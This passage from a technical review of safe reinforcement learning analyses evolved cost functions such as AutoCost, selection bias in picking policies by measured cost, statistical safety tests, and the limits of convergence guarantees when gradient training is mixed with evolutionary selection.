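No policy can have a negative original cost, so CPO can't meet a negative limit and concentrates on lowering cost while neglecting reward. Aiming below the limit works better when some policy can achieve a cost below it. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) proves that a Lagrangian-type method can satisfy its constraints by training against slightly stricter ones. In that paper, "zero violation" means that expected cost stays within the limit, so unsafe steps can still happen.

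The version with negative costs fails because the changes in distance cancel out over an episode, leaving a total cost equal to the starting distance minus the final distance. A robot that starts 2 metres from the nearest hazard, drives through one and finishes 3 metres away has a total cost of −1, which satisfies a limit of zero.

### What an intrinsic cost teaches the critic

AutoCost keeps the original cost, which He and colleagues call extrinsic, and adds an intrinsic cost computed by a small neural network with weights θ. The learner's constraint applies to the sum of the two.

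Suppose a robot spends five steps at the edge of a hazard without entering it. The original cost is zero throughout, so the episode gives the cost critic no signal to penalize the approach. If the intrinsic cost is 0.2 at each of these steps, the critic learns a discounted future cost of about 0.98 for the state where the robot reaches the edge. Gradient updates can then train the robot to avoid the edge even if no episode in the batch contains a violation.

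The search has two levels. For each θ, the inner level trains a policy π_θ to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_{original + intrinsic}(π) ≤ d,

and the outer level chooses θ to minimise J_original(π_θ). The outer level has to leave out the intrinsic cost. Otherwise, the search could improve a candidate's score just by shrinking the intrinsic cost, with no change in how often the robot enters a hazard.

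### How the search works

The network has eight inputs, four hidden units and one output, which gives 41 weights and biases. Its inputs are lidar readings that show how close hazards are in different directions. A sigmoid function keeps the intrinsic cost positive. The search runs as follows:

1. Create 50 networks with random weights.
2. For each network, train one policy with CPO and another with Lagrangian PPO, both with a limit of zero on the summed cost.
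3. Average the original costs of the two trained policies to score the network.
4. Keep the five networks with the lowest scores. If more than five score zero, keep the five whose policies earn the most reward.
5. Mutate the survivors to make the next population, either by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the weights or by multiplying the weights by random factors.

Step 4 resembles the feasibility-first rule of the constrained cross-entropy method, applied to cost functions. Training two policies per network matters because a cost function that suits one method can harm the other, as the hand-made versions showed. Because the score is an average, a network whose policies have costs of 0 and 0.2 still ties with one whose policies both have 0.1. Only a score of zero means that neither policy had any measured violations.

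No network in the first generation scored zero, but a growing number did in later generations. After seven generations, He and colleagues took the zero-scoring network with the highest reward and named it IC4SRL, short for "intrinsic cost for safe RL".

### A limit that the learner cannot meet

A sigmoid's output is always above zero, so every step adds some intrinsic cost and no policy can bring the summed cost to zero. The training curves are consistent with this. With IC4SRL, the original cost soon fell to zero for both methods, but the summed cost never reached the limit.

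The intrinsic cost therefore also works like a negative limit. If it were 0.01 at every step of a 1,000-step episode, it would add 10 to the total, so limiting the sum to zero would be the same as limiting the original cost to −10. CPO had already eliminated violations with a limit of −1, so part of its improvement could come from this implied limit. The result for Lagrangian PPO is better evidence that it matters where the cost is applied, because negative limits alone did not help that method. A direct test would replace IC4SRL with a constant equal to its average, which would keep the implied limit but remove the warning near hazards.

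Applying the limit d to the sum of the original and intrinsic costs also changes what d means. If a designer wants an original cost of at most 25 and sets d to 25, a policy that stays far from hazards and accumulates an intrinsic cost of 3 is allowed an original cost of up to 22, while one that works beside hazards and accumulates 15 is allowed only 10. The learner is therefore solving a different CMDP from the one the designer specified, and any bound that CPO provides on cost applies to the sum. For a positive limit, the outer ranking would at least have to test whether the original cost is within d instead of minimising it.

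### Transfer and lost reward

He and colleagues retrained policies with IC4SRL in the search environment and in five new ones, using five random seeds for each environment. In three of the new environments, the same robot had to push a box, avoid solid pillars, or do both. The other two kept the original task but replaced the robot, one with a wheeled car and one with a four-legged robot.

With IC4SRL, Lagrangian PPO converged to zero measured violations in all six environments. CPO did so in all but the four-legged robot's environment, where it failed to earn meaningful reward with or without the extra cost. In the tests of new tasks and obstacles, neither method reached zero violations without IC4SRL.

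The extra cost lowered the reward of both methods, although the paper's abstract describes performance as comparable with the baselines. The paper has learning curves but no table of final returns, so it is hard to state precisely how much the reward fell.

Transfer between robots is plausible because the network receives only the lidar readings for hazards or pillars. This is also a limitation, since the intrinsic cost is the same whether the robot is parked beside a hazard or driving towards it at full speed. The safety index that Ma and colleagues use includes speed:

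φ = σ + D_minⁿ − Dⁿ − kḊ,

where D is the distance to the obstacle, D_min is the safe distance, Ḋ is the rate at which D changes, and σ, n and k are positive constants. With σ = 0.1, n = 1, D_min = 1 and k = 0.5, a stationary robot at a distance of 1.5 has an index of −0.4. If it approaches at a speed of 2, the index is 0.6. Their learner, built on SAC, must keep the index at or below zero, or reduce it if it is already higher. They report no violations after convergence in any test environment, but a designer has to choose the formula and its constants.

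IC4SRL assigns cost to the area around each hazard, much like a wider safety margin. He et al. compared it with hand-set margins of 1.25, 1.5, 1.75 and 3 times the original size. Only the largest margin eliminated violations, and it yielded much less reward than IC4SRL. They tested nothing between 1.75 and 3, so a margin of 2 or 2.5 might have narrowed the gap. The comparison also favours the evolved cost because the search selected it for high reward from several hundred candidates.

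When He and colleagues trained on IC4SRL alone, violations were rarer than with the original cost alone but still occurred. The evolved cost can therefore supplement the original constraint but cannot replace it.

### The cost of 700 training runs

The search involved 700 training runs if all seven generations trained a full population of 50 networks, with two policies per network. It took 54.1 hours on a 32-core computer with two graphics cards, which could handle half a population at a time. One run in the same environment took 3.8 hours, so 14 half-populations would take 53.2 hours, close to the reported total. The 700 runs would take about 111 days if done one after another.

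The search also needs a lot of experience. The plotted runs last more than eight million steps, so 700 runs of that length would use over 5.6 billion. ERL and CEM-RL score an actor by running a few episodes, whereas AutoCost must train two policies to score one cost function. This much training is easier to justify if the evolved cost function transfers to many tasks, as IC4SRL did within Safety Gym. He and colleagues caution that IC4SRL is tied to that benchmark's features and that other learning methods may need a more conservative cost.

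All of these runs can violate the constraint while the policy is learning. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023), a survey whose authors include all three of AutoCost's, lists AutoCost as safe only after convergence and without a theoretical guarantee. In the AutoCost paper, He and colleagues note that an expected cost of zero means the same as safety at every state. This is true when costs cannot be negative, but their evidence for zero expected cost is an average over a limited number of episodes.

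*Learn With Imagination* (2023) addresses safety during training with a safeguard on the robot's actions. It reports no training violations on four representative tasks, and tests the policy without the safeguard after each epoch. The safeguard became almost inactive as the policy learned. AutoCost needs no such safeguard, but its search should be run in a simulator.

### Later searches for a cost function

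Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) criticise AutoCost's evolutionary search as inefficient. In *E2CFD*, the closest later method, they replace random mutation with a large language model that writes several cost functions as code. A person rejects any that contradict the safety requirement. The program then trains a policy under each remaining function, scores the results and combines the functions in a weighted sum, with more weight on those that scored well. The language model uses the best sum so far to write new candidates.

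Scoring policies early in training saves time but gives up some safety. On a Safety Gym task with three seeds, ordinary PPO entered a hazard in 22% of episodes. E2CFD reduced this to zero when it scored policies late in training, and to 2.3% when it scored them early. E2CFD took 1.6 times as long to train as PPO with late scoring, and 1.08 times as long with early scoring. With a different scoring function and late scoring, the robot entered a hazard in 1.3% of episodes but completed the task in only 87%.

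E2CFD adds the cost to the reward as a penalty and has no separate cost constraint or Lagrange multiplier, so its result does not show whether language-model search would improve a constrained learner. The result is also weak evidence about transfer, because the hazards stayed in the same places throughout the experiment.

Zhao and colleagues describe an earlier method that evolves the function used by a safety filter, which corrects a policy's actions before the robot carries them out. The amount of data this method needs grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions.

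Other researchers obtain a more informative cost without evolutionary search. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) infers the cost from feedback, using about 1,950 queries in one comparison. In seven of 11 environments, its policies performed within about 80% of the best Lagrangian PPO run. *TraCeS* (2025) learns how much each step contributed to a violation from labels on whole trajectories. The rule-based cost in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* led to fewer collisions than a simple collision signal, with similar or higher success.

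A signal at every step may not warn of danger. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* used CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to score how closely a simulated race car's view matched descriptions of danger. A useful score would be higher at a step shortly before contact than at other steps more than half the time, but none of the CLIP scores met this standard. Training also used the danger score only as an average in the multiplier update, which discarded its timing. AutoCost preserves timing by adding the intrinsic cost at each step, where the cost critic can learn from it.

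In the same racing experiments, lower cost largely reflected less driving, and no policy completed a stage of the route. He and colleagues did not measure distance travelled or how early IC4SRL rises before a violation. Comparing IC4SRL's scores before contact with those at other times, and reporting goals reached alongside cost, would show how much of the improvement comes from early warning and how much from more cautious movement.

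## Testing a policy that was selected for low measured cost

AutoCost keeps cost functions whose policies had few measured violations, and a constrained hybrid keeps actors whose episodes had a low measured cost. Both measurements are samples, so a candidate can be selected because it is safe or because it was lucky in the sample. The selected candidate's measured cost is therefore, on average, lower than its true cost.

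Suppose ten actors each have a true expected cost of 27, the limit is 25, and the cost of an episode is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. None of the actors is feasible, but after one episode each, every actor has a 42% chance of a measured cost of 25 or less, and the chance that at least one looks feasible is about 99.6%. The lowest of the ten measured costs averages about 11.6, but the actor that produced it still has a true expected cost of 27.

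If each actor runs for 100 episodes, the standard deviation of its average falls to 1. The chance that at least one actor looks feasible drops to about 21%, and the lowest average rises to about 25.5. However, one generation then takes 1,000 episodes. At 1,000 steps per episode, that is the entire training budget of Hu and colleagues' experiments.

More candidates make the bias worse. For N equally good actors with n episodes each, the lowest average is expected to be

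μ − k_N σ/√n,

where μ is the true cost, σ is the standard deviation of one episode and k_N is 1.54 for ten actors, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. If a search keeps the lowest-cost actor it has ever seen, N is the number of actors evaluated in the whole run, not in the last generation.

Feasibility-first ranking has a milder form of the same bias. It picks the actor with the highest return among those that look feasible, so it doesn't select the luckiest cost measurement, but every actor it considers had a lucky one. In the example, the winner's measured cost averages about 17.7 if return is unrelated to luck in cost. Safety-Oriented Search has the same problem when it continues from the copy with the lowest estimated rate of rule violations.

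Selection still helps if the actors' true costs also vary. With a mean true cost of 27 and a standard deviation of 5, the lowest of ten single-episode scores averages about 9.8, and the true cost of the actor with that score averages about 23.6. The selected actor is typically safer than average, but much less safe than its score suggests. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in *Conformal Policy Control* for anyone who estimates the risk of several policies and deploys the most ambitious one that still looks safe.

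### A bound that allows for the number of candidates

One remedy gives every actor an upper confidence bound on its cost and accepts only actors whose bound is within the limit. For actor i with average measured cost Ĉᵢ, the bound is

Uᵢ = Ĉᵢ + z σ/√n,

where a standard normal variable exceeds z with probability δ/N. Each bound then fails with probability δ/N, so the chance that any of the N bounds fails is at most δ. The designer can pick any actor for any reason, and its true cost will be at or below its bound with confidence 1 − δ.

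With ten actors, 100 episodes each and δ = 5%, z is 2.58, so an actor's average cost must be 22.4 or less to pass. Without the correction, z would be 1.64 and the threshold would be 23.4. If all ten actors had true costs just above 25, there would then be a 40% chance that at least one would pass.

The number of candidates has a modest effect on the threshold. For 1,000 actors it falls only to 21.1. The larger difficulty is that the formula assumes a normal distribution with a known spread. If the designer knows only that an episode's cost lies between 0 and B, a standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, replaces the margin with

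B √(ln(N/δ)/(2n)).

If a robot can incur a cost of 1 at each of 1,000 steps, B is 1,000 and the margin for ten actors is 163, which is too large to be useful when the limit is 25. Reducing the margin to 5 would take about 106,000 episodes per actor.

The correction also covers only policies that have run, so it excludes the mean of the elites in CEM-RL and an ERL learner that has taken gradient steps since its last episode.

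### Testing one policy on fresh episodes

It is usually cheaper to choose one policy first and then test it. The designer stops training, fixes the weights, runs m new episodes and accepts the policy if

C̄ + z s/√m ≤ d,

where C̄ and s are the average and standard deviation of the new costs. Only one policy takes the test, so z no longer depends on N. With 100 test episodes and δ = 5%, the winner in the first example, whose true cost is 27, would pass about once in 7,000 attempts. Selection and testing together take 110 episodes, compared with 1,000 for testing all ten actors.

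The average has to exclude the episode whose low measured cost led to the policy's selection. If the designer included it with nine new episodes, the average cost would be about 25.5 instead of 27.

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines*, built this separation into what they call Seldonian algorithms. The algorithm divides its data into two parts. It uses the first to search for a candidate, by any method, and the second only for a safety test. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "no solution found" instead of a policy. For a cost limit, the requirement is

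Pr(the algorithm returns a policy with J_C > d) ≤ δ.

The search can use its own data to predict whether a candidate will pass. In the example above, a policy with a true cost of 23.4 would pass only half the time, so the search should aim for a true cost of about 21.7, at which a policy would pass 95% of the time.

The requirement limits how often the whole procedure returns an unsafe policy. It does not mean that 95% of the policies that pass are safe. If a search never finds a safe policy, every policy that passes is unsafe, even though at most 5% of runs return one.

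Repeated testing weakens the guarantee. If a designer retrains after each failure and runs ten tests at δ = 5%, policies just above the limit have a 40% chance of passing at least once. Each test needs new episodes and a share of the total δ, such as 0.5% for each of ten planned tests. Once episodes from a failed test enter the replay buffer, they are training data and cannot be used in the next test.

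### Micro Neural Policies

*Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (Cao, Curcio and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar separation to an evolution strategy. To fit on a microcontroller, its networks have two hidden layers of 2 to 32 units each. The tasks are balancing a pole on a moving cart and flying a quadrotor to a target, with strict limits on position, angle and speed.

A scenario consists of a starting state and a sequence of disturbances, such as sensor noise. Training then proceeds as follows:

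1. Choose a small set of representative scenarios.
2. Test pairs of noisy copies of the policy, with opposite changes to the weights, in the scenarios where the current policy does worst. Move the weights towards the copies with higher fitness.
3. Check the resulting policy on the whole set. It must break no constraint in any scenario, and its lowest return becomes the claimed minimum, β.
4. Run the policy in new scenarios drawn from the full distribution. If any scenario produces a violation or a return below β, add it to the set and go back to step 2.
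5. If the policy passes, enlarge the region of starting states and repeat.

For a single constraint, the fitness in step 2 is

h = J − λC − (μ/2)C²,

where J and C are the average return and violation and μ sets the strength of the quadratic penalty. There is no critic.

Step 3 has the bias described above, because the search has trained on those same scenarios. Step 4 removes it. Cao and colleagues call this step statistical model checking, and a policy that passes comes with the statement

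Pr(return < β or any constraint violation) ≤ ε, with confidence at least 1 − δ.

They set both ε and δ to 1%. For ε, this means that at most one new scenario in 100 should end in a violation or a low return. For δ, it is the chance that a worse policy passes the test because of a lucky draw of scenarios. Both figures apply to a fixed number of steps, starting states drawn evenly from the tested region, and the simulated disturbances.

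A policy with one tiny violation in every episode could satisfy a CMDP's constraint but would fail this test on the first scenario. Because the policy either passes or fails each scenario, the test needs no assumption about the spread of costs, and the formula that Marzari and colleagues use for sampled inputs applies. For ε = δ = 1%, the formula requires 459 consecutive scenarios without a violation.

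The published test is longer. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026), which introduced the search and test that Cao and colleagues use, reports that a policy must complete well over 1,000 scenarios in a row without a failure. The length matters because the method repeats the test after each failure without reducing δ. A policy with a failure probability above 1% would complete 1,000 scenarios without a failure less than once in 23,000 tests, so even 200 rounds would keep the total chance of a false pass below 1%. The stated confidence therefore looks sound despite the repetition, if later versions use a test of the same length.

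Cao and colleagues trained five network sizes for each task and control frequency. The table shows how many passed. "Residual" means that the network only adds a correction to a fixed linear controller.

| Task | SAC with multiplier | Residual SAC with multiplier | Evolution strategy | Residual evolution strategy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pole, 50 Hz | 0/5 | 3/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Pole, 100 Hz | 1/5 | 2/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
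| Quadrotor, 50 Hz | 0/5 | 0/5 | 3/5 | 5/5 |
| Quadrotor, 100 Hz | 0/5 | 0/5 | 4/5 | 5/5 |

The SAC policies had an easier test, which checked only for constraint violations in the smallest region. But the evolution strategy could retrain on the scenarios it had failed, and it used up to 1,000 processor cores for one to four hours on the pole task and sometimes for more than ten hours on the quadrotor. SAC trained for about three hours on one core. The table therefore shows which complete procedure produced policies that pass, but not how much of the difference is due to the search method, the retraining or the amount of computation.

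*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) reports the actual failure rates of SAC with a multiplier on the same two tasks, which range from 2.55% on the pole task to 54.05% on the quadrotor with a large region of starting states. A policy that fails in 2.55% of episodes has a 46% chance of completing 30 test episodes without a violation, so a short evaluation could easily miss the problem.

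Policies that others had published as finished did little better. In *SMC-ES*, Curcio and colleagues tested 25 pre-trained policies from a public collection on four simulated robots, and six passed. The test checked only that the robot never entered an unhealthy state, such as falling.

They also trained their own policies on six robots with a speed limit. All six passed, and on five of the robots their verified minimum returns exceeded the average returns reported for RCPO. RCPO's mean violation costs ranged from 3.7 to 22.6, but RCPO limits only average cost. Search without a critic can therefore satisfy a strict constraint on these tasks, though it needs a lot of computation. Training on the related Hopper task without a speed limit would have taken about 2,900 hours on one processor, compared with 4 to 18 hours with a graphics card for the gradient methods.

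### Risk control in Conformal Policy Control

A fresh test accepts or rejects a finished policy. Prinster and colleagues instead adjust how far a new policy may depart from one already known to be safe. Let π₀ be the safe policy, π the new one and ℓ the loss from an action, such as 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Data from the safe policy can estimate the new policy's expected loss, because

E_π[ℓ] = E_π₀[(π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)) ℓ],

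where x is the situation and a the action. If the new policy chooses an action four times as often as the safe one did, each recorded loss from that action counts four times.

The method caps this ratio at a threshold β (unrelated to the minimum return above). If the safe policy violates a constraint 2% of the time and no action becomes more than three times as likely, the new policy can violate it at most 6% of the time. In practice the permitted change may be larger, because the extra probability may go to harmless actions. The method uses recorded data to find the largest β that keeps expected loss within a chosen tolerance α.

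This search could suffer from the same selection bias, so it starts at the safe end and moves towards more ambitious policies. A value of β qualifies only if it and every more cautious value meet the tolerance, after a small adjustment for limited data, so one lucky estimate far from the safe policy is not enough to qualify a value. The rule requires candidates that can be ordered from cautious to ambitious, and a population of actors has no such order.

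Conformal Policy Control limits expected loss to α, averaged over the random calibration data and the next action. Unlike Micro Neural Policies, it has no separate confidence level δ, so an unlucky calibration set can produce a policy whose loss is above α. It requires a bounded loss and an environment that does not change.

Prinster and colleagues tested the approach on medical question answering, active learning and the design of biological molecules. In molecule design, moderate risk control sometimes improved the search by avoiding wasted trials on infeasible designs. The approach would be harder to apply to robot control, because the actors in ERL and CEM-RL are deterministic and so have no ratio of action probabilities to cap. Even with random actions, the ratios multiply over an episode, so a ratio of 1.01 at each of 1,000 steps becomes about 21,000.

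### Flight control under faults

A Delft study, *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2024), tested a hybrid more broadly but without a probability bound. (It is separate from the review with the same main title.) Gavra and van Kampen trained controllers for a simulated Cessna Citation II to follow commanded changes in pitch and roll. Their method combines ERL, a TD3 learner, the crossover from proximal distilled ERL and the mutation from Safety-Oriented Search. The mutation measures sensitivity in states near the edge of safe flight, such as a roll angle of 60° or more. The method addresses safety only through this mutation and a reward penalty for crashing early.

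Training used normal flight conditions. The tests added six faults, including iced wings and a jammed rudder, and three other changes, which were high speed, high altitude, and sensor noise with a gust of wind. Each result is an average over 30 evaluations from three random seeds, and t-tests compare the tracking errors. The best actor from a population of 50 had a 45% lower tracking error than TD3 alone when the ailerons were limited to 1° of movement, but TD3's error was about 6% lower than that actor's when the rudder was jammed.

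Gavra and van Kampen appear to have picked the best actor separately for each test case. If they picked it using the same evaluations they report, its reported error is biased downwards, and the t-test doesn't correct for this. With 50 equally good actors and 30 independent evaluations each, the best would appear significantly better than an equally good TD3 policy about 30% of the time. The aileron result, with a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, is too strong to explain this way, but smaller differences might not be. An aircraft would also need a way to choose the right actor in flight, which the study leaves to future work.

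The study states that its policies "do not benefit from safety guarantees". Thirty evaluations could support only a weak guarantee. If a controller stayed within safe flight in all 30, and the evaluations were independent, the probability of leaving it could be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence. To apply the 1% standard of Micro Neural Policies to all ten cases together, a designer could divide δ by ten and require 688 episodes without a violation in each case, or 6,880 in total.

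### What a passed test leaves out

The Delft tests address a weakness of the stricter method, whose probability statement holds only for the conditions it sampled. When Cao and colleagues flew their best policies on a real quadrotor, the plain evolved policies completed the course, but the residual policies crashed at both control frequencies. Every residual policy had passed the test in simulation, and the residual policies had done better than the plain ones in a more detailed simulator from the manufacturer. Cao and colleagues blame the fixed linear controller, which relies on an approximate model of the aircraft.

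Sampling a wider range of starting states does not necessarily solve this. In the sim-to-real study, Curcio and colleagues propose using the size of the tested region to judge whether a policy is ready for deployment, because policies from the first stage of training, tested on a small region, failed in later trials. But the residual quadrotor policies that crashed came from a group whose tested regions were larger, on average, than those of the plain policies that flew. A large region helps only if the simulator represents the real aircraft well throughout it.

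Changing the policy after the test also invalidates the result. Engineers often compress a large network to fit a small device, and the compressed version can act differently. Cao and colleagues avoid this by training small networks from the start. Their policies occupy 0.5 to 7.5 kilobytes, so the network that passes the test can run on a microcontroller without compression.

A test also covers only the costs the designer chose to measure. In the Delft study, TD3 earned the highest return but moved the control surfaces far more roughly than the population of 50 did. On the study's smoothness measure, where values closer to zero are smoother, TD3 scored about −1,500 and the population about −5. A test of tracking error alone would not reveal the wear that this rough movement would add to a real aircraft's actuators.

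The test takes place after training, so it can't prevent harm during training. The search in Micro Neural Policies learns from scenarios in which its policies fail, which is acceptable only in a simulator. Running the final test on hardware would also be unsafe, because it would detect violations only after they had caused damage. A policy that violates a constraint in 5% of episodes would do so, on average, once in the first 20.

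## Which guarantees survive when gradient updates and selection are mixed

A test on fresh episodes is valid for any fixed policy, regardless of how it was trained. Guarantees about training break more easily because each proof depends on assumptions about how one policy leads to the next. A hybrid method can violate these assumptions if selection changes weights that only gradient steps were assumed to change, or if gradient steps move actors that were assumed to be random samples.

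### CPO's bound on the next policy

CPO limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old policy and the new one. This divergence compares the probabilities that two policies give to each action, averaged over the states the old policy visits. Within this trust region, CPO picks the policy with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost is within the limit. The predictions use the old policy's episodes, so they ignore the fact that the new policy will visit different states. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proved a limit on the resulting error:

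J_C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)².

Here δ is the largest KL divergence allowed. ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, when the new policy chooses one action in a state and the old policy acts afterwards.

The formula follows from a more general bound on the difference in cost between any two policies. That bound has an error term of 2γε/(1 − γ)² times the average total variation distance, another measure of how much the action probabilities differ. A KL divergence of δ limits this distance to √(δ/2), so the error term is at most √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)².

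With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the slack is

0.1414 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.0001 ≈ 140.

For a limit of 25, the bound therefore allows a cost of 165. If the cost of a step lies between 0 and 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the bound excludes no policy in this example. Lowering the slack to 2.5 with the same ε would require a KL limit of about 0.000003. In practice ε also tends to shrink when the policy changes less, but ε is a maximum over all states, which nobody can measure.

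Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that keeps cost within the limit with no slack, but its steps would be very small when γ is close to 1. The practical version of CPO uses approximations and shortens each step until the estimated constraints hold. If the policy still ends up too far outside the limit, CPO takes a step that only lowers cost. In Achiam and colleagues' experiments, CPO kept cost close to the limit through most of training, while a method with a learned multiplier sometimes overshot the limit.

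Mutation and crossover are not constrained by the trust region, and injection replaces an actor with a policy that may behave quite differently. Consider two policies that each add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to a single action. The KL divergence between them is Δ²/(2 × 0.1²), where Δ is the difference between their mean actions, so a limit of 0.01 allows a difference of about 0.014. A mutation that shifts the mean action by 0.3 produces a divergence of 4.5, which is 450 times the limit. The actors in ERL and CEM-RL are deterministic, so the divergence between two of them is infinite wherever their actions differ. CPO also needs episodes from the current policy, but most of the data in ERL's buffer comes from other actors.

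The general bound covers any two policies, so a hybrid could use it to check a mutated copy before accepting the copy as a replacement. The copy would have to stay within the KL limit and have a predicted cost of at most d. The formula would then apply again, but its slack of 140 makes the check nearly useless. Testing the copy on 100 fresh episodes is far more informative, since the margin for that test was only 1.6 in the earlier example.

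### RCPO's convergence and the jumps made by selection

RCPO's guarantee concerns the end of training. Tessler and colleagues prove that the policy and the multiplier λ converge, with probability 1, to a point where the policy is feasible. The proof has these main conditions:

- The step sizes for the policy and for λ each add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum.
- The step size for λ, divided by the one for the policy, shrinks to zero.
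- Returns and noise are bounded, and the weights stay in a bounded region.
- Every local minimum of the discounted cost that guides the policy satisfies the actual constraint.

The last condition prevents the policy from getting stuck where no small change lowers its cost but the cost is still too high. For a torque limit, Tessler and colleagues note that applying no torque minimises both the discounted and the average cost. The condition is therefore met if gradient descent can reach such a policy from any starting weights.

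Fixed learning rates do not meet the step-size conditions. The rates in the robot experiments have a small ratio, 1/600, but the conditions require the ratio to keep falling.

In ERL, selection changes the learner's data but never its weights, so the gradient may no longer point towards an increase in the learner's own penalised return. In CEM-RL and Safety-Oriented Search, selection changes the weights directly. These changes need not get smaller as training continues, and a single one can undo many gradient steps.

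Suppose the limit is 25 and λ is high enough for gradient training alone to settle at a cost of 20. Every five generations, selection by return replaces the policy with a faster one that has a cost of 40. Gradient updates then lower the cost, giving 40, 32, 26, 22 and 20 over the five generations. The average is 28, so λ keeps rising even though gradient training alone would settle well within the limit. If the cycle continues, λ settles where the average cost over a cycle is 25. The policy itself does not converge, so its final cost depends on when training stops.

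The simplest fix is to turn selection off after a set generation and continue with RCPO alone, trained on the learner's own data. The theorem places no condition on the starting weights, so it applies from then on, regardless of earlier jumps. A designer could also shrink the jumps fast enough that their total size is finite. Genetic soft updates would make this easy, since they already move the learner only part of the way towards a better copy.

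Selection might help with the condition on local minima, because a large mutation can escape a region where gradient updates are stuck at an infeasible policy. The theorem does not cover this benefit.

### A claimed proof for gradients with selection

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperation and Competition*, claim to prove that policy gradients still converge when agents also copy weights from one another. They simulate a flock of 15 or 30 agents, each with its own policy, which learn with a shared critic. In every round, the method ranks the agents by their reward over 20 steps. A low-ranked, or junior, agent then copies the weights of a randomly chosen senior agent with probability

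p = 1 − F_junior / F_senior,

where F_junior is the junior agent's fitness and F_senior is the average fitness of the senior agents.

The proof starts from a known result that the gradient of an actor-critic method converges to zero when there is no copying. The next step is the claim that every junior agent eventually copies a senior one. Agents that never become junior converge by the known result, and the others converge because they copy agents that have converged.

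The proof does not establish that every junior agent eventually copies. That would require the copying probabilities to add up to infinity, or one of them to equal 1, and the proof shows neither. If the probabilities were 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, an agent would have a 50% chance of never copying. Probabilities can shrink like this in practice because p approaches zero as the junior agents' fitness catches up with the senior agents'.

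The formula also fails when fitness is negative. If a junior agent scores −20 and the senior agents average −10, p is 1 − 2 = −1, so the junior agent never copies even though it scored worse. Negative scores are possible because hitting an obstacle gives a reward of −40, and the only positive reward in the experiments is at most 1 per step.

The last part of the proof assumes that at least one agent never becomes junior. But Guo and colleagues note that an agent with a good policy can score badly because of its location, so every agent could have a bad round. Copying a converged agent once is not enough either, because the copy may rank low again and receive another agent's weights. The agents also share an environment, so when one changes its policy, its neighbours' rewards change, and a gradient that had reached zero may become nonzero.

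These problems are hard to fix together because the argument requires the copying probabilities to sum to infinity, so that every junior agent copies at least once, while the weights can converge only if copying stops or the agents become nearly identical. A finite sum would ensure that copying stops, but some agents might then never copy. Ending the copying after a fixed round avoids the conflict, because the result for ordinary gradients then applies if its own assumptions hold.

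Even a correct proof would not guarantee that cost limits are met, because the method only penalizes obstacles in the reward. A zero gradient means only that small changes no longer improve the objective. The experiments are more encouraging. In the published snapshots of 30 agents, almost a third were inside an obstacle after training with independent Q-learning, which has no copying, compared with none after training with the hybrid.

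### Moving actors away from the fitted Gaussian

Gradient steps break an assumption in Wen and Topcu's theorem for the constrained cross-entropy method, which is that every actor is sampled from the current Gaussian. CEM-RL updates half its actors with gradient steps before ranking them, so the population has a different distribution, which depends on the critic and the replay buffer.

This can change where the search stops. Suppose the best value of a weight is 0.50 and the Gaussian has narrowed around it. An error in the critic moves the five trained actors to 0.52, which lowers their true returns so little that their ranking depends on noise in the evaluations. If three trained actors and two untrained ones become elites, the new mean is 0.512. Selection may later push the mean back, but the search no longer settles at 0.50, and the point where selection and the gradient updates balance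 will shift whenever the critic changes.

Importance weights could correct the distribution in principle, by counting each actor according to how likely the original Gaussian was to produce it. That likelihood is hard to compute after thousands of gradient steps, and even a much simpler change would make the importance weights unstable. If training shifted each of 70,000 network weights by only a hundredth of its standard deviation, the importance weights would typically vary by a factor of about 14. With five trained actors, one could easily dominate the average.

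Another way to restore the sampling assumption is to refit the Gaussian only to untrained actors. The trained actors could still collect data and be candidates for the final policy, but they would no longer guide the search, which is the main reason CEM-RL includes them. Ending the gradient steps after a set generation would also restore the assumption. With either change, the theorem's other conditions would still have to hold, including populations that grow without limit.

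### Testing a gradient step as one more candidate

The evolution strategy of Diouane and colleagues is a better basis for a hybrid, because its proof depends less on where a candidate comes from than on the test for accepting it. The method keeps one current policy with weights x and a step size σ. In each iteration it proceeds as follows:

1. Sample and run several policies near x, then rank them, with any that exceed the cost tolerance placed last.
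2. Combine the best directions into a single direction v, and run the trial policy x + σv.
3. Accept the trial policy if its measured return is at least (κ/2)σ² higher than the current one's and its measured cost is at most d + ε_cσ.
4. Increase σ after an acceptance and reduce it after a rejection.

The constant κ sets the required improvement in return, and ε_c sets the tolerance on cost. Suppose κ = 8, ε_c = 2 and the cost limit is 25. At σ = 1, a trial policy must improve the return by at least 4 and may have a measured cost of up to 27. At σ = 0.5, the required improvement is 1 and the highest allowed cost is 26. The tolerance shrinks to zero as the steps shrink. The starting policy must also pass the cost test, so this method, unlike the constrained cross-entropy method, cannot start far outside the limit.

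Requiring a minimum gain protects against noise. If each estimate of return has an error of at most σ², a measured gain of 4σ² means a true gain of at least 2σ². The proof still holds if some estimates have larger errors, as long as most are accurate and the variance of the errors shrinks quickly enough.

Under these conditions, the step size goes to zero. If the policies stay in a bounded region, some of them approach a feasible limit. At that limit, no direction that the method kept trying can improve the return at first order while staying feasible. Other directions might still improve it, and the limit may not be the best feasible policy.

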